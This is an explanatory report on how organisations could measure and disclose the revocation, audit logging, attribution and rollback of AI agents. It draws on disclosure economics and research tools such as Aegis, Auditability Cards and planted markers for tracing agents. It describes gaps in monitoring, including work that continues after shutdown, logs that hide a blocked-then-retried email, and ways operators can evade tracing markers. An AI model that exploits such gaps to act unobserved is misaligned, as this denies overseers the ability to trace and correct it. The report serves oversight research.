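# What organisations disclose about revocation, audit trails, attribution and rollback in AI agents

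## Agents, deployers and the four things they could report

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools that can change things outside the system. Software that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and sends the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the refund letter is not. Businesses use agents to automate work in sales, support, personnel and IT, to write and test code, and to fill in forms and make bookings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, conducted in June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents reported that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

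Agents are attractive because nobody has to approve each step. But after a bad step, people must be able to withdraw the agent's access, find a record of what it did, trace the action to whoever is responsible, and undo the effects. Organisations publish few figures on how well they can do any of this.

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, uses the term for "identified and authorized software that uses language models to interact with external resources", which would include a system that only reads a database. Staufer and colleagues use stricter criteria for their index of 30 products: at least three tool calls without human input, write access to a computer, a choice of tools, and the ability to handle loosely specified tasks. Write access matters most for accountability because there is nothing to undo if a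 system can't make changes.

### How one action reaches the outside world

Suppose a shopper writes to a retailer that her order never arrived. The retailer's software sends her message to a model with instructions and a list of available tools. The model generates text that names a tool, "issue refund", with an order number and an amount. That text has no effect by itself. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, permissions, memory and logs, reads the text, applies any rules the retailer has set, and calls the tool. The tool presents a credential to the payment service, typically an access token, which is data that the service accepts as proof of permission. The payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes to the model for the next step.

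Most of what an organisation could report therefore concerns the harness and the services behind it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) illustrates this with a model that performs well on a benchmark while its harness grants credentials too broadly or requests approval only after the irreversible step.

The credential links the action to a person. South treats an agent as another client application, so the outside service must recognise the agent software, and a human user must log in and delegate specific permissions to it. In practice, agents often act under the user's own identity, and the outside service cannot tell the agent from the user. South instead recommends "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent proves what the user has permitted while remaining identifiable as an agent. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard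 for connecting models to outside data and tools, and the MCP server then has to log in to the final service itself. According to South, the protocol did not fully standardise that last login as of October 2025, and companies often relied on their own solutions. At each step, the record can lose the name of the person who made the request.

### Who builds, who runs and who is affected

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the one that puts an agent to work. A developer that runs its own agents is also a deployer. A customer buys from either. The retailer is the developer's customer, and the shopper is the retailer's customer. An affected third party neither ordered nor operated the agent. Shi and DiFranzo's examples are a passenger whose travel is cancelled by a booking agent and a colleague whose work changes when an agent edits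 a shared repository.

Developers and deployers also know different things. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to configure their own agents, as typical of its class in that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. In the refund case, only the retailer knows how many refunds were wrong, and only the developer can examine why the model proposed them.

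Most public evidence concerns developers, because deployers publish little. The AI Agent Index covers only publicly available products and excludes agents that companies build for internal use. For deployers, the closest source to a census is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), an analysis of public documents from 2,972 companies, which the companies could correct and supplement. It found that 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, 15.4% say they can trace the ethical impacts of their AI to a responsible person or organisation, and only 2.7% report a formal registry of their AI models. A language model extracted the answers and analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, so individual answers may be wrong. The figures also cover AI in general, not agents specifically. Still, a company that does not publish whether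 a human oversees its AI is unlikely to publish how fast it can cut off an agent.

### Revocation, audit trail, attribution and rollback

Revocation means withdrawing an agent's credentials and permissions so that it can no longer act. A stop control only halts a running agent and may leave its credentials valid. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four run autonomously with no documented way to do so. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. These facts don't establish whether an agent loses its authority when it stops.

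Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case where work continues after an agent is shut down. Before shutdown, the agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token that started the work and sees the process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the queued message and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. The confirmation shows only that a system accepted or attempted the cancellation, the revocation that one named token no longer works, and the exit that one process ended. None of them covers credentials derived from that token or work that other services had already accepted. Cutting off everything downstream could interrupt authorised work, because a shared worker may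 also be acting for someone else whose permission still stands.

Revocation also takes time, partly by design. Access tokens in Microsoft's identity service last one hour by default. If an administrator deletes a user account, Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, may take up to an hour to respond because it waits for the existing token to expire. To shorten the delay, Microsoft offers a channel that lets the identity service notify the application in near real time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that revocation is faster if tokens expire after, say, five minutes, or are checked online whenever an agent presents one, but that either measure slows every transaction.

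An audit trail is the stored record of what an agent did, under whose authority and in what context. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST defines an audit log only as a chronological record of system activities (*audit log*), but says an audit trail must be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events from inception to result (*audit trail*). *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of logs that fall short. In one, the log contains a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. In another, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent retries with modified content, and a human approves the second version. A log that holds only the customer query and the sent email would look the same as the log of a run in which no email was blocked.

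Attribution means tracing an action to the agent, the account and the person or organisation responsible for it. The chain may run from a user through an agent, an add-on skill and a tool to an outside service. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent had delegated the task. When an agent shares an employee's login, its actions are recorded under the employee's name, whether or not she knew about them.

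Rollback means restoring the state that existed before the action. Where that is impossible, the only remedy is compensation, which can mean paying, apologising, rebooking or issuing a correction. A programmer can revert a change to a code repository but cannot recall a public release that others have copied. In retail and travel, Shi and DiFranzo observe that a mistaken change to a shopping cart is easy to reverse, while a nonrefundable ticket, a cancelled reservation or an issued refund may call for compensation. Revoking an agent's authority does not undo any of these actions. Zhu and Wang state that even proof that the authority has ended does not prove that anyone has reversed the agent's earlier effects.

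### A refund agent in numbers

In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent that takes 1,000 actions. The harness logs 940 of them, and the retailer can trace 800 to a responsible person. Staff notice wrong refunds and order the agent's access revoked at 10:00. Its last working credential stops working at 10:45. The staff find 60 wrong refunds and recover 45. These figures give each function an accountability metric, a number that measures how well someone can stop, record, trace or undo the agent's actions.

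| Function | Calculation | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | 940 ÷ 1,000 actions | 94% recorded |
| Attribution | 800 ÷ 1,000 actions | 80% attributed |
| Revocation | 10:00 to 10:45 | 45 minutes to revoke |
| Rollback or compensation | 45 ÷ 60 wrong refunds | 75% recovered |

These figures depend on what the retailer chooses to count. The retailer cannot tell from the agent's log that 60 actions are missing, so it needs a second count, for instance from the payment service. (It is a coincidence that there were also 60 wrong refunds.) If the retailer divided the 800 traceable actions by the 940 logged ones instead of all 1,000, it could advertise 85% attribution rather than 80%. If the harness had halted the agent at 10:01, the retailer could truthfully report a stop within one minute, even though a credential stayed valid for another 44 minutes.

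The recovery figure leaves out the most information. It counts the number of refunds rather than their value, so the 15 unrecovered refunds might account for most of the loss. It covers only the errors that staff found. It also combines cancelled payments, which are rollback, with later claims against people who had already received the money, which are closer to compensation. The 94% recorded figure means only that an entry exists for those actions, and the entry may not be enough to reconstruct what happened. Researchers have more exact measures for several of these points. Nian and colleagues, for example, count an action as attributed only if the whole chain of responsibility can be recovered.

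Despite these weaknesses, the four numbers give far more information than the usual alternative, a sentence such as "we have logging and human oversight". The retailer could truthfully publish that sentence, but it would be just as true if the harness had logged 94 actions instead of 940, or if the last credential had stopped working on the following Thursday. A control is a mechanism, such as the log or the switch that disables a token, and a description is a statement that the control exists. Only a metric lets an outsider judge how well the control works, compare two deployers, or notice that one of them has got worse.

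Shi and DiFranzo ask researchers to distinguish between controls that are documented, controls that someone has observed during an action, and controls that change an outcome. Companies seldom report more than the first kind. In the public material that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO analysed, policies, committees and high-level oversight appear more often than evidence of operational controls, escalation routes or monitoring.

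### Disclosure to whom

Disclosure means giving information to someone outside the organisation, and the four main audiences need different things. A shopper whose card the agent has charged by mistake needs to know which transaction it was, which company is responsible, and how to get it corrected. The 94% figure doesn't help her. A business customer choosing between two refund agents would want the 45-minute figure, preferably in the contract. A regulator investigating the wrong refunds would need the underlying records, including the permissions and the version of the refund policy in force that morning. The public, including researchers and journalists, needs figures it can compare across companies.

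A disclosure written for one audience seldom serves another. A confidential report to a regulator gives the public no information, and publishing the full log would expose shoppers' personal data. This causes problems for a scheme that does not specify its audience, as Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) of the Brookings Institution found in the first reporting cycle of the Hiroshima AI Process framework. Through this framework, the G7 countries invite organisations to describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. Its flexibility helped a diverse group of organisations take part, but it limited comparability and left purpose, audience and use uncertain.

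A reporting gap exists when an organisation does not publish a figure or fact that an outsider would need, whether or not the organisation holds it. A gap is therefore weak evidence about the control itself. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and reserve "None" for confirmed absence. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO likewise coded unclear disclosures as "insufficient information" rather than assuming that the practice was missing.

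If the invented retailer published nothing, an outsider could not tell why. The explanation from incentives is that the retailer has the figures, or could easily get them, but keeps quiet because publishing them would do it more harm than good. The explanation from system design is that nobody can calculate the figures because the harness, the credentials and the outside services never produced the necessary records. The explanation from divided responsibility is that the records are split among the developer, the retailer and the payment service, or among departments within each, and nobody has the job of combining them and reporting the result.

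## Why an organisation might not report: three explanations from theory

### Silence as an admission

Two economists argued in 1981 that it is rational for outsiders to assume the worst when a company gives them no figures, and that a company which expects this will publish even mediocre figures. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his statement. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have made more money by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they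 should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers pay only for the lowest number consistent with his statement, so he earns the most by stating the true number.

The same reasoning applies to companies that can publish a score. Suppose each company has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it can stop, record, trace and undo its agents' actions. Suppose also that the scores are evenly distributed and that customers pay according to the score they expect. If every company is silent, customers expect 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing, which leaves the silent ones with an average of 25. Those above 25 now publish too, the average drops to 12.5, and so on until only a company scoring zero has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates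 it with students' grades.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but cannot misreport it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If the refund retailer had room for one percentage in its brochure, it would report that 94% of actions are recorded, rather than that 80% are attributed or that 75% of wrong refunds are recovered. A sceptical customer would correctly infer that the missing percentages are no better than 94%, but she couldn't tell how much worse they are.

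The argument works only if customers know that the figure exists, can check it, and react when it is missing. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Full human oversight" is closer to the doctor's claim, while "Our last credential stopped working after 45 minutes" is closer to the diamond's weight, as long as the customer can see the records behind it.

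Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is hard to check. A patient who cannot judge a doctor's skill can still notice whether the illness comes back, so a good doctor can afford to promise her money if it does. Likewise, a retailer that cannot prove its recovery rate could promise to repay every wrong charge, and customers should be suspicious if it refuses. However, Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often, so warranties may be less dependable in practice than in his model.

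Customers also have to know what to ask. Grossman's case against disclosure laws assumes that buyers can ask for the relevant facts, and he accepts in a footnote that such a law appears useful when buyers don't know what those facts are. A customer who doesn't know that a stopped agent may keep a valid credential won't ask for a revocation time or think worse of an organisation that doesn't report one.

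### Why companies can stay silent anyway

In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, companies stay silent because disclosure is costly. In Smith's version, a company publishes its score only if the score, minus the cost of publishing, is at least the score outsiders assume for silent companies. Suppose the cost is 10 points. Companies scoring below 20 then stay silent, and outsiders assume they score 10, which is their average. A company scoring 20 is left with 10 if it publishes, the same as if it stayed silent, but a company scoring 15 would be left with only 5.

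With evenly distributed scores, the threshold is twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 or more nobody publishes. At a cost of 30, the threshold is 60, so even a company with an above-average score of 55 stays silent, and silence no longer proves bad news. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that traders cannot tell whether the withheld information is bad or good.

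Publishing figures on agents might, for example, mean paying an auditor or letting attackers know how long a stolen credential stays usable. The risk of helping competitors, which economists often have in mind, is a less convincing reason not to publish. Smith distinguishes news that encourages rivals, such as strong demand for a common product, from news about a company's own strengths, such as technical progress, which may discourage them. A fast revocation time is one of a company's own strengths, so publishing it should do little to help competitors unless it also reveals how to copy the method.

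Lawsuits are another cost, and they can distort disclosure as well as prevent it. Grossman describes how, under a broad disclosure law, a buyer may sue after something goes wrong, claim that the seller withheld a material fact, and search the seller's records. Sellers who expect this may disclose so much that buyers can no longer find what matters. Legal pressure may therefore lead a company to report without giving outsiders a usable figure.

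Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the company's future earnings. In his model, outsiders cannot tell whether the manager has the information. Milgrom had assumed that buyers can detect when a salesman is withholding something, which left this case open. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a seller tests a product and the test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result says nothing and looks the same to buyers as one whose test was inconclusive.

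To see how much cover this provides, keep the score from 0 to 100, but suppose that each company has no figure with probability q and cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders know q but not which companies lack a figure. Let x be the score at which a company with a figure is indifferent between publishing and silence. Companies that have a figure above x publish. The silent companies are of two kinds:

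- Companies without a figure make up a share q of the total, and their true scores average 50.
- Companies with a figure below x make up a share (1−q)x/100, and their scores average x/2.

Outsiders value a silent company at the average over both groups. At the threshold, that average must equal x, which is what the company would get by publishing:

x = [50q + (1−q)x²/200] ÷ [q + (1−q)x/100]

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives

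qx + (1−q)x²/200 = 50q

and the solution is x = 100√q ÷ (1 + √q). If half of all companies have no figure, the threshold is 41.4. If one in ten has none, it is 24.0. For 1,000 companies, the equation gives these results:

| Probability of having no figure (q) | Silence threshold (x) | Silent, no figure | Silent, figure below threshold | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 24.0 | 100 | 216 | 684 |
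| 0.5 | 41.4 | 500 | 207 | 293 |
| 0.9 | 48.7 | 900 | 49 | 51 |

When many companies measure nothing, those with bad figures can stay silent and be mistaken for them. A company that scores 10 and doesn't disclose it is assumed to score 24.0 if one company in ten has no figure, and 41.4 if half have none. In the second case, a company with excellent controls but no figures is also assumed to score 41.4, and it can't do better until it starts measuring.

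In the table, about two-thirds of silent companies are hiding a figure at q = 0.1, but only about one in twenty are at q = 0.9. An outsider who assumes that every silent company is hiding a figure will therefore usually be right only where measurement is common.

Dye's argument requires outsiders to know q, but Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) point out in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* that he does not explain how they would learn it. For a listed company, investors could infer q from the share price after the company stays silent. No share price reflects only a company's control over its agents, so a customer has to guess q, and if she guesses too high she gives silent companies too much credit. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also let managers choose how likely they are to obtain the information, whereas Dye treats that probability as fixed. Their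 version fits agents better, because a company decides whether to build the log that would give it a figure.

Whether cost or Dye's model better explains a company's silence depends on whether outsiders know it has the information. Smith suggests cost where the company clearly has the information, for instance when it redacts a contract that it must file with the regulator. He suggests Dye's model for cases such as drug trials, where investors may not know whether results have arrived. A company that advertises a complete log of its agents' actions has told everyone that it could count them. If it then publishes no count, it would struggle to convince outsiders that it has none.

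### Records that never existed

Companies in Dye's model may lack a figure, but Dye does not say why. One explanation, from system design, is that a company can write a report at any time but can record an action only as it happens. If the harness did not save an address before an agent overwrote it, the company cannot recover the address from that system, even with more money or under a court order. Someone may still find it in a backup or ask the customer for it, but reconstructing it this way may be slow and incomplete.

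A record can also lack the information needed to answer the question, like the database log without a query or result that Nian and colleagues describe. Even several accurate records may not be enough when combined. Suppose the refund agent's log shows a refund of $40 at 10:02. The payment service's log shows two refunds of $40 in that minute, both from the retailer's account, because an employee handling complaints issued one using the same login. Unless the two logs share a transaction number, the retailer cannot tell a regulator which customer received the agent's refund, even if it hands over both logs in full.

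Some figures need a record that nobody would keep for everyday work. To report how long revocation took, the retailer needs the time of the revocation order and the time the last credential stopped working, including any derived from the original. An engineer who only wants the agent to process refunds has no reason to store either time.

This explanation does not excuse the company. People chose the harness, the logging settings and when old logs are deleted, and they may have chosen badly or to save money. The claim is only that after those choices, the company could not produce the figure, whether or not it wanted to publish it.

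### Many hands, and nobody to answer

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a customer with contractual rights.

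Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition. A retailer could put its 45-minute revocation time on a web page without anyone being entitled to ask why it took so long. Conversely, it could answer fully to a regulator in private and publish nothing. Meeting Bovens's definition therefore depends on whether anyone has a duty to answer and whether anyone has a right to ask. If nobody has either, a figure may go unreported without anyone hiding it.

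It can be hard to say who should have the duty. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known. He rejected two common answers: blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, who may have known nothing about the decision, and blaming the whole group, which ignores the differences between what its members did.

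The refund agent is also a case of many hands. One engineer gave it a credential with no spending limit, and a manager removed the approval step to shorten the queue. The developer updated the model, and the payment service accepted the requests. A perfect audit trail would list all these contributions, but it would not settle who has to explain the wrong refunds to the shopper, so good technical attribution does not guarantee accountability in Bovens's sense.

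When the problem lies within one company, an outsider can get around it by holding the whole company responsible and leaving it to sort out the rest, which Bovens calls corporate accountability. Someone inside must still collect the credential times from the security team and the records of wrong refunds from customer service, and that may be nobody's job. The problem is harder between companies, because the retailer, the developer and the payment service have no common superior. Unless a contract or a law obliges them to share records, each can truthfully say it has only part of the information.

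### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict that companies will often publish nothing, so ordinary silence cannot distinguish between them. Pressure can. It may come from a regulator's order, a lawsuit, a customer with a contractual right to see records, or an incident that is already public. The evidence on agents has to be judged by whether it fits these predictions:

| Explanation | Without pressure | When someone compels an answer | Evidence against it |
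|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Companies publish good figures and omit bad ones | Figures that already existed appear quickly | Companies withhold flattering figures that would cost little to publish |
| System design | Even companies that want to report have no figure, or only an estimate | Records are still missing, or cannot answer the question | A complete answer appears within days |
| Divided responsibility | Several teams or companies hold parts of the record, and nobody combines them | Records exist but arrive late and in pieces, or never reach the person who must act or report | One team holds all the records and has the job of reporting them |

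A company that volunteers a bad figure may be protecting its reputation or avoiding a lawsuit, so the disclosure does not refute the explanation from incentives. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and that simple disclosure models cannot explain how often they do.

Forcing a company to disclose does not remove its incentive to hide things either. A company under investigation can answer narrowly, wait until the last permitted day, or report that it has no record without having looked very hard. It might say "We do not have that figure" because its system never produced the record, because it avoided producing one, or because the person answering did not know that another team had it.

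Delay is just as ambiguous. A company that takes six weeks to list the accounts its agent changed may have spent that time reconstructing records, waiting for a supplier, or having its lawyers shorten the list. The most useful evidence is who had the information and when. If engineers had the complete list on the second day, missing records cannot explain the remaining weeks. If the people who approve public statements also saw it that day, divided responsibility is an unlikely explanation too, and incentives are the most likely one left. If those people received the list only in the sixth week, it was probably delayed somewhere between the engineers and them.

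The explanations can also all apply at once, and each can reinforce the others. Poor logging raises q in Dye's model, which makes it easier for companies with bad figures to pass as companies with none. If better systems reduced q from 0.5 to 0.1, companies with figures between 24.0 and 41.4 would start to publish them, without any direct change to their incentives. Conversely, a manager who expects a bad result has a reason not to pay for the log. Divided responsibility has a similar effect, because the team that would pay for better records may not be the team that answers for the errors. To outsiders, a figure split among three companies also looks like one that does not exist.

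A company publishes a figure only if the records exist, someone combines them, and the company is willing to release the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies have the records, 20 of those combine them, and 10 of those 20 are willing to publish. A law that made every company willing would double the number reporting from 10 to 20. The other 80 would still have no figure to publish, so the increase would not show that incentives were the only cause of non-reporting.

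## Formal measures and tests of agent records, tracing, revocation and reversal

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to build systems that could produce the figures companies do not publish. Recording an agent's actions took few resources, but tracing, revoking and reversing them was harder, largely because other organisations hold part of the evidence. These attempts help test whether companies publish no figures because their systems cannot produce them. If that is the reason, researchers should also fail, or succeed only by using more resources than most companies would accept.

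### Measuring a log

Nian and colleagues derive five properties of a log from what an auditor should be able to conclude about an action. The auditor needs action recoverability to establish what happened, lifecycle coverage to establish the context, policy checkability to determine whether the action broke a rule, responsibility attribution to identify who was responsible, and evidence integrity to judge how far to trust the evidence.

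All but the last can be expressed as fractions. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions that matter under its company's ten rules, and the run passes through ten phases, such as a retry or a wait for approval. Its log might score as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions with any entry in the log ÷ all relevant actions | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| Record fidelity | Fields kept ÷ fields needed to reconstruct the action, averaged over logged actions | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
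| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases visible in the log ÷ phases that occurred | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Rules that the log can settle ÷ all rules | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility ÷ all relevant actions | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |

The refund agent's 94% was an action coverage rate, the easiest of these measures to score well on. A log that recorded only "tool called" for every action would have full coverage but almost no fidelity. Phase coverage can mislead too, because a missing phase may have lasted one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure gap burden, the total length of the missing phases.

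As with the refund agent, most of these fractions need a count from outside the log. Researchers have one because they designed the run. A deployer could get one by giving its agent test tasks with known actions and checking whether the log records them. This would only estimate how the log performs in daily use, but that is much better than having no estimate, and the deployer would not need to rebuild its systems.

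Evidence integrity has four levels:

- **Level 0, none:** someone can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1, append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link ties them together.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow.
- **Level 3, signed:** entries or batches carry a digital signature, which an outsider can check without relying on the company's system.

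A company cannot raise the level of an old log. If it signs last year's records today, the signature shows only that nobody has altered them since the signing. Even a signature made at the time of the entry does not show that the entry was accurate or that the system logged every action, so a log could reach level 3 with half the actions missing.

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it meets a threshold on each of these measures, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. Two companies with very different logs could therefore both claim that their systems are auditable.

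### One missing field

Suppose a company lets an agent email its customers only if an employee approves each message first. The log stores the recipient, text and time of a million emails, but has no field for the approver. An auditor could read every entry and still not know whether the company had followed its rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable and treat this as a separate result from compliance or violation.

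The missing field also makes every other rule about approval impossible to check. The auditor cannot tell whether the approver had the required training, whether anyone approved their own request, or whether approval came after the last edit. If these are three of the company's ten rules, the decidability rate cannot exceed 70%, however many more emails the company logs in the same format.

The general proof rests on the fact that checking whether a rule was followed requires every field the rule refers to. If one of those fields is missing from every log entry that could bear on the rule, the log cannot settle the question. Nian and colleagues say this is "not a deep result", but in practice it means that whoever designs the log has to know the rules in advance.

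In many companies lawyers write the rules and engineers design the log, so a field can go missing simply because nobody compared the two.

Some rules remain undecidable even when the record has every field. A program can mechanically check whether an approval came before an email, but not whether the email disclosed something that might identify a customer, because that depends on what the text means and what the reader already knows.

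### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of tests. They built all the tools themselves and used no commercial deployments.

A program called Agent Audit examined the source code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and classified 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. This affects accountability indirectly, because the record of what a tool did is less trustworthy if nobody validates what goes into it. But a project can have an unchecked input and an excellent log, so the findings don't measure how well these projects keep records.

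The figure of 617 also includes unconfirmed findings. The researchers used a later version of the program to scan OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. That version raised 680 findings, then classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those 615 concerned privileges that OpenClaw intentionally grants to its extensions. The false-positive rate may be quite different for the six projects, where the program placed 134 findings in its highest confidence tier.

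The second test is much more relevant to the explanation from system design. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against a set of rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so no user would notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

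The 8.3 milliseconds cover machine time but not the time people spend on held calls and false alarms. At 10,000 harmless calls a day, an error rate of 1.2% would produce 120 false alarms. Storage is probably a smaller problem. At an assumed 10 kilobytes per record, an agent that made a million calls a day would add about 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

Privacy is a harder problem because Aegis stores the full input and output of each call, which for a customer service agent would include names, addresses and complaints. Data protection law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and mention redaction and restricted access as possible remedies, but have not shown which would leave the log detailed enough for an audit.

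Integration could take more work than everything else. Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks, but it records only the calls that pass through it. If an agent can also reach a database through an old script, someone has to find that route and close it or log it separately. Aegis also captures only the immediate executor and the session, so the chain back to whoever delegated the task is incomplete. A company could therefore reach a high coverage rate with Aegis and still have poor attribution.

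The third test measures what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, subtly biases each agent's choice of words so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words). With all agent identifiers removed, reported agent-level attribution was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Those other methods scored below the 17% to 25% expected from picking an agent at random, so the measure is presumably stricter than simply naming the right agent. The method attributes text, so it cannot show which agent took an action such as issuing a payment, and it works only if someone set it up before the text was written.

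To encourage disclosure, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card to accompany papers, benchmarks and agent software. It has six questions: which actions the system records, which phases it covers, which rules an auditor can check, how much of the responsibility chain is available, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they answer the first question by listing the fields Aegis stores, and they acknowledge that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

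The card would improve on a statement like "we have logging and human oversight", but the sample contains no coverage rate, fidelity score or other percentage. A company could fill in the whole card without publishing any of the measures defined in the same paper. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured all five properties on one deployed system. They have shown that keeping a good record is practical, but they have not shown how a real company's record would score.

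### From an observed action to an account

Investigators can use a log only if they know whose log to request. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent of unknown origin harasses or defrauds someone. The victim can see the messages. The vendor that hosts the model can see the model calls and the customer account behind them, but cannot tell which of its sessions is causing the harm.

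The proposed solution is to plant something recognisable in material that the agent will read. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, might put an invented reference code in a reply to the agent. The body notes the time and asks the vendor to search its logs for the code within a short period around that time. Victims can't search the logs themselves. If the vendor finds a matching account, it can warn or suspend it, or give its details to the authorised body for investigation or legal process.

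The vendor can find an exact code reliably if it reaches the model. Sometimes it won't, because the agent's software may summarise a web page or mistranscribe a phone call first. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers made of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a certain topic. They planted five at a time and counted a session as a match if a classifier detected at least three or four of them. With no attempt at evasion, the results were:

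| Setting | Markers required | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A false-match rate of 1.5% applies to every session in the search window, so if 10,000 other conversations were taking place, the search would return about 150 unrelated ones along with the right one. Planting nine markers and requiring six would lower the false-match rate to 0.20%, or about 20 conversations, but would find only 79.0% of the marked conversations. The output is therefore a ranked list of leads, and if a vendor suspended every account on it, most of those suspended would be the wrong customers.

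The tests have other weaknesses. A language model generated the conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. The marked examples for web pages and hacking exercises were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. An operator who deliberately alters what the agent reads can reduce the success rate, sharply for conversations, but this can also damage the agent's work.

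Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the account belongs to a company with 5,000 employees, the company still has to work out who set up the agent and who asked it to act. The method also can't trace agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, and it fails if the vendor has deleted the log.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to explain an incident. They distinguish between information that belongs in an incident report and more sensitive records that developers and deployers should retain in case an investigator asks:

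| Records | In the incident report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and session identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training information, change logs and, for serious cases, access to the system itself |
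| Tool information | Tool name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

No single organisation is likely to have all of this information. The developer has the training information, the deployer may have the activity log, and the user may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could open. Records of the tool's state are especially easy to lose. If an agent empties a shopping cart and nobody saved its contents, the log may show the click but not which items were removed.

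Even a well-kept log may not last long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, as of 2025, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A victim who comes forward 40 days after an incident may therefore find that the record has been deleted. The company has a good reason to delete records, since keeping everyone's conversations for years would create a privacy risk.

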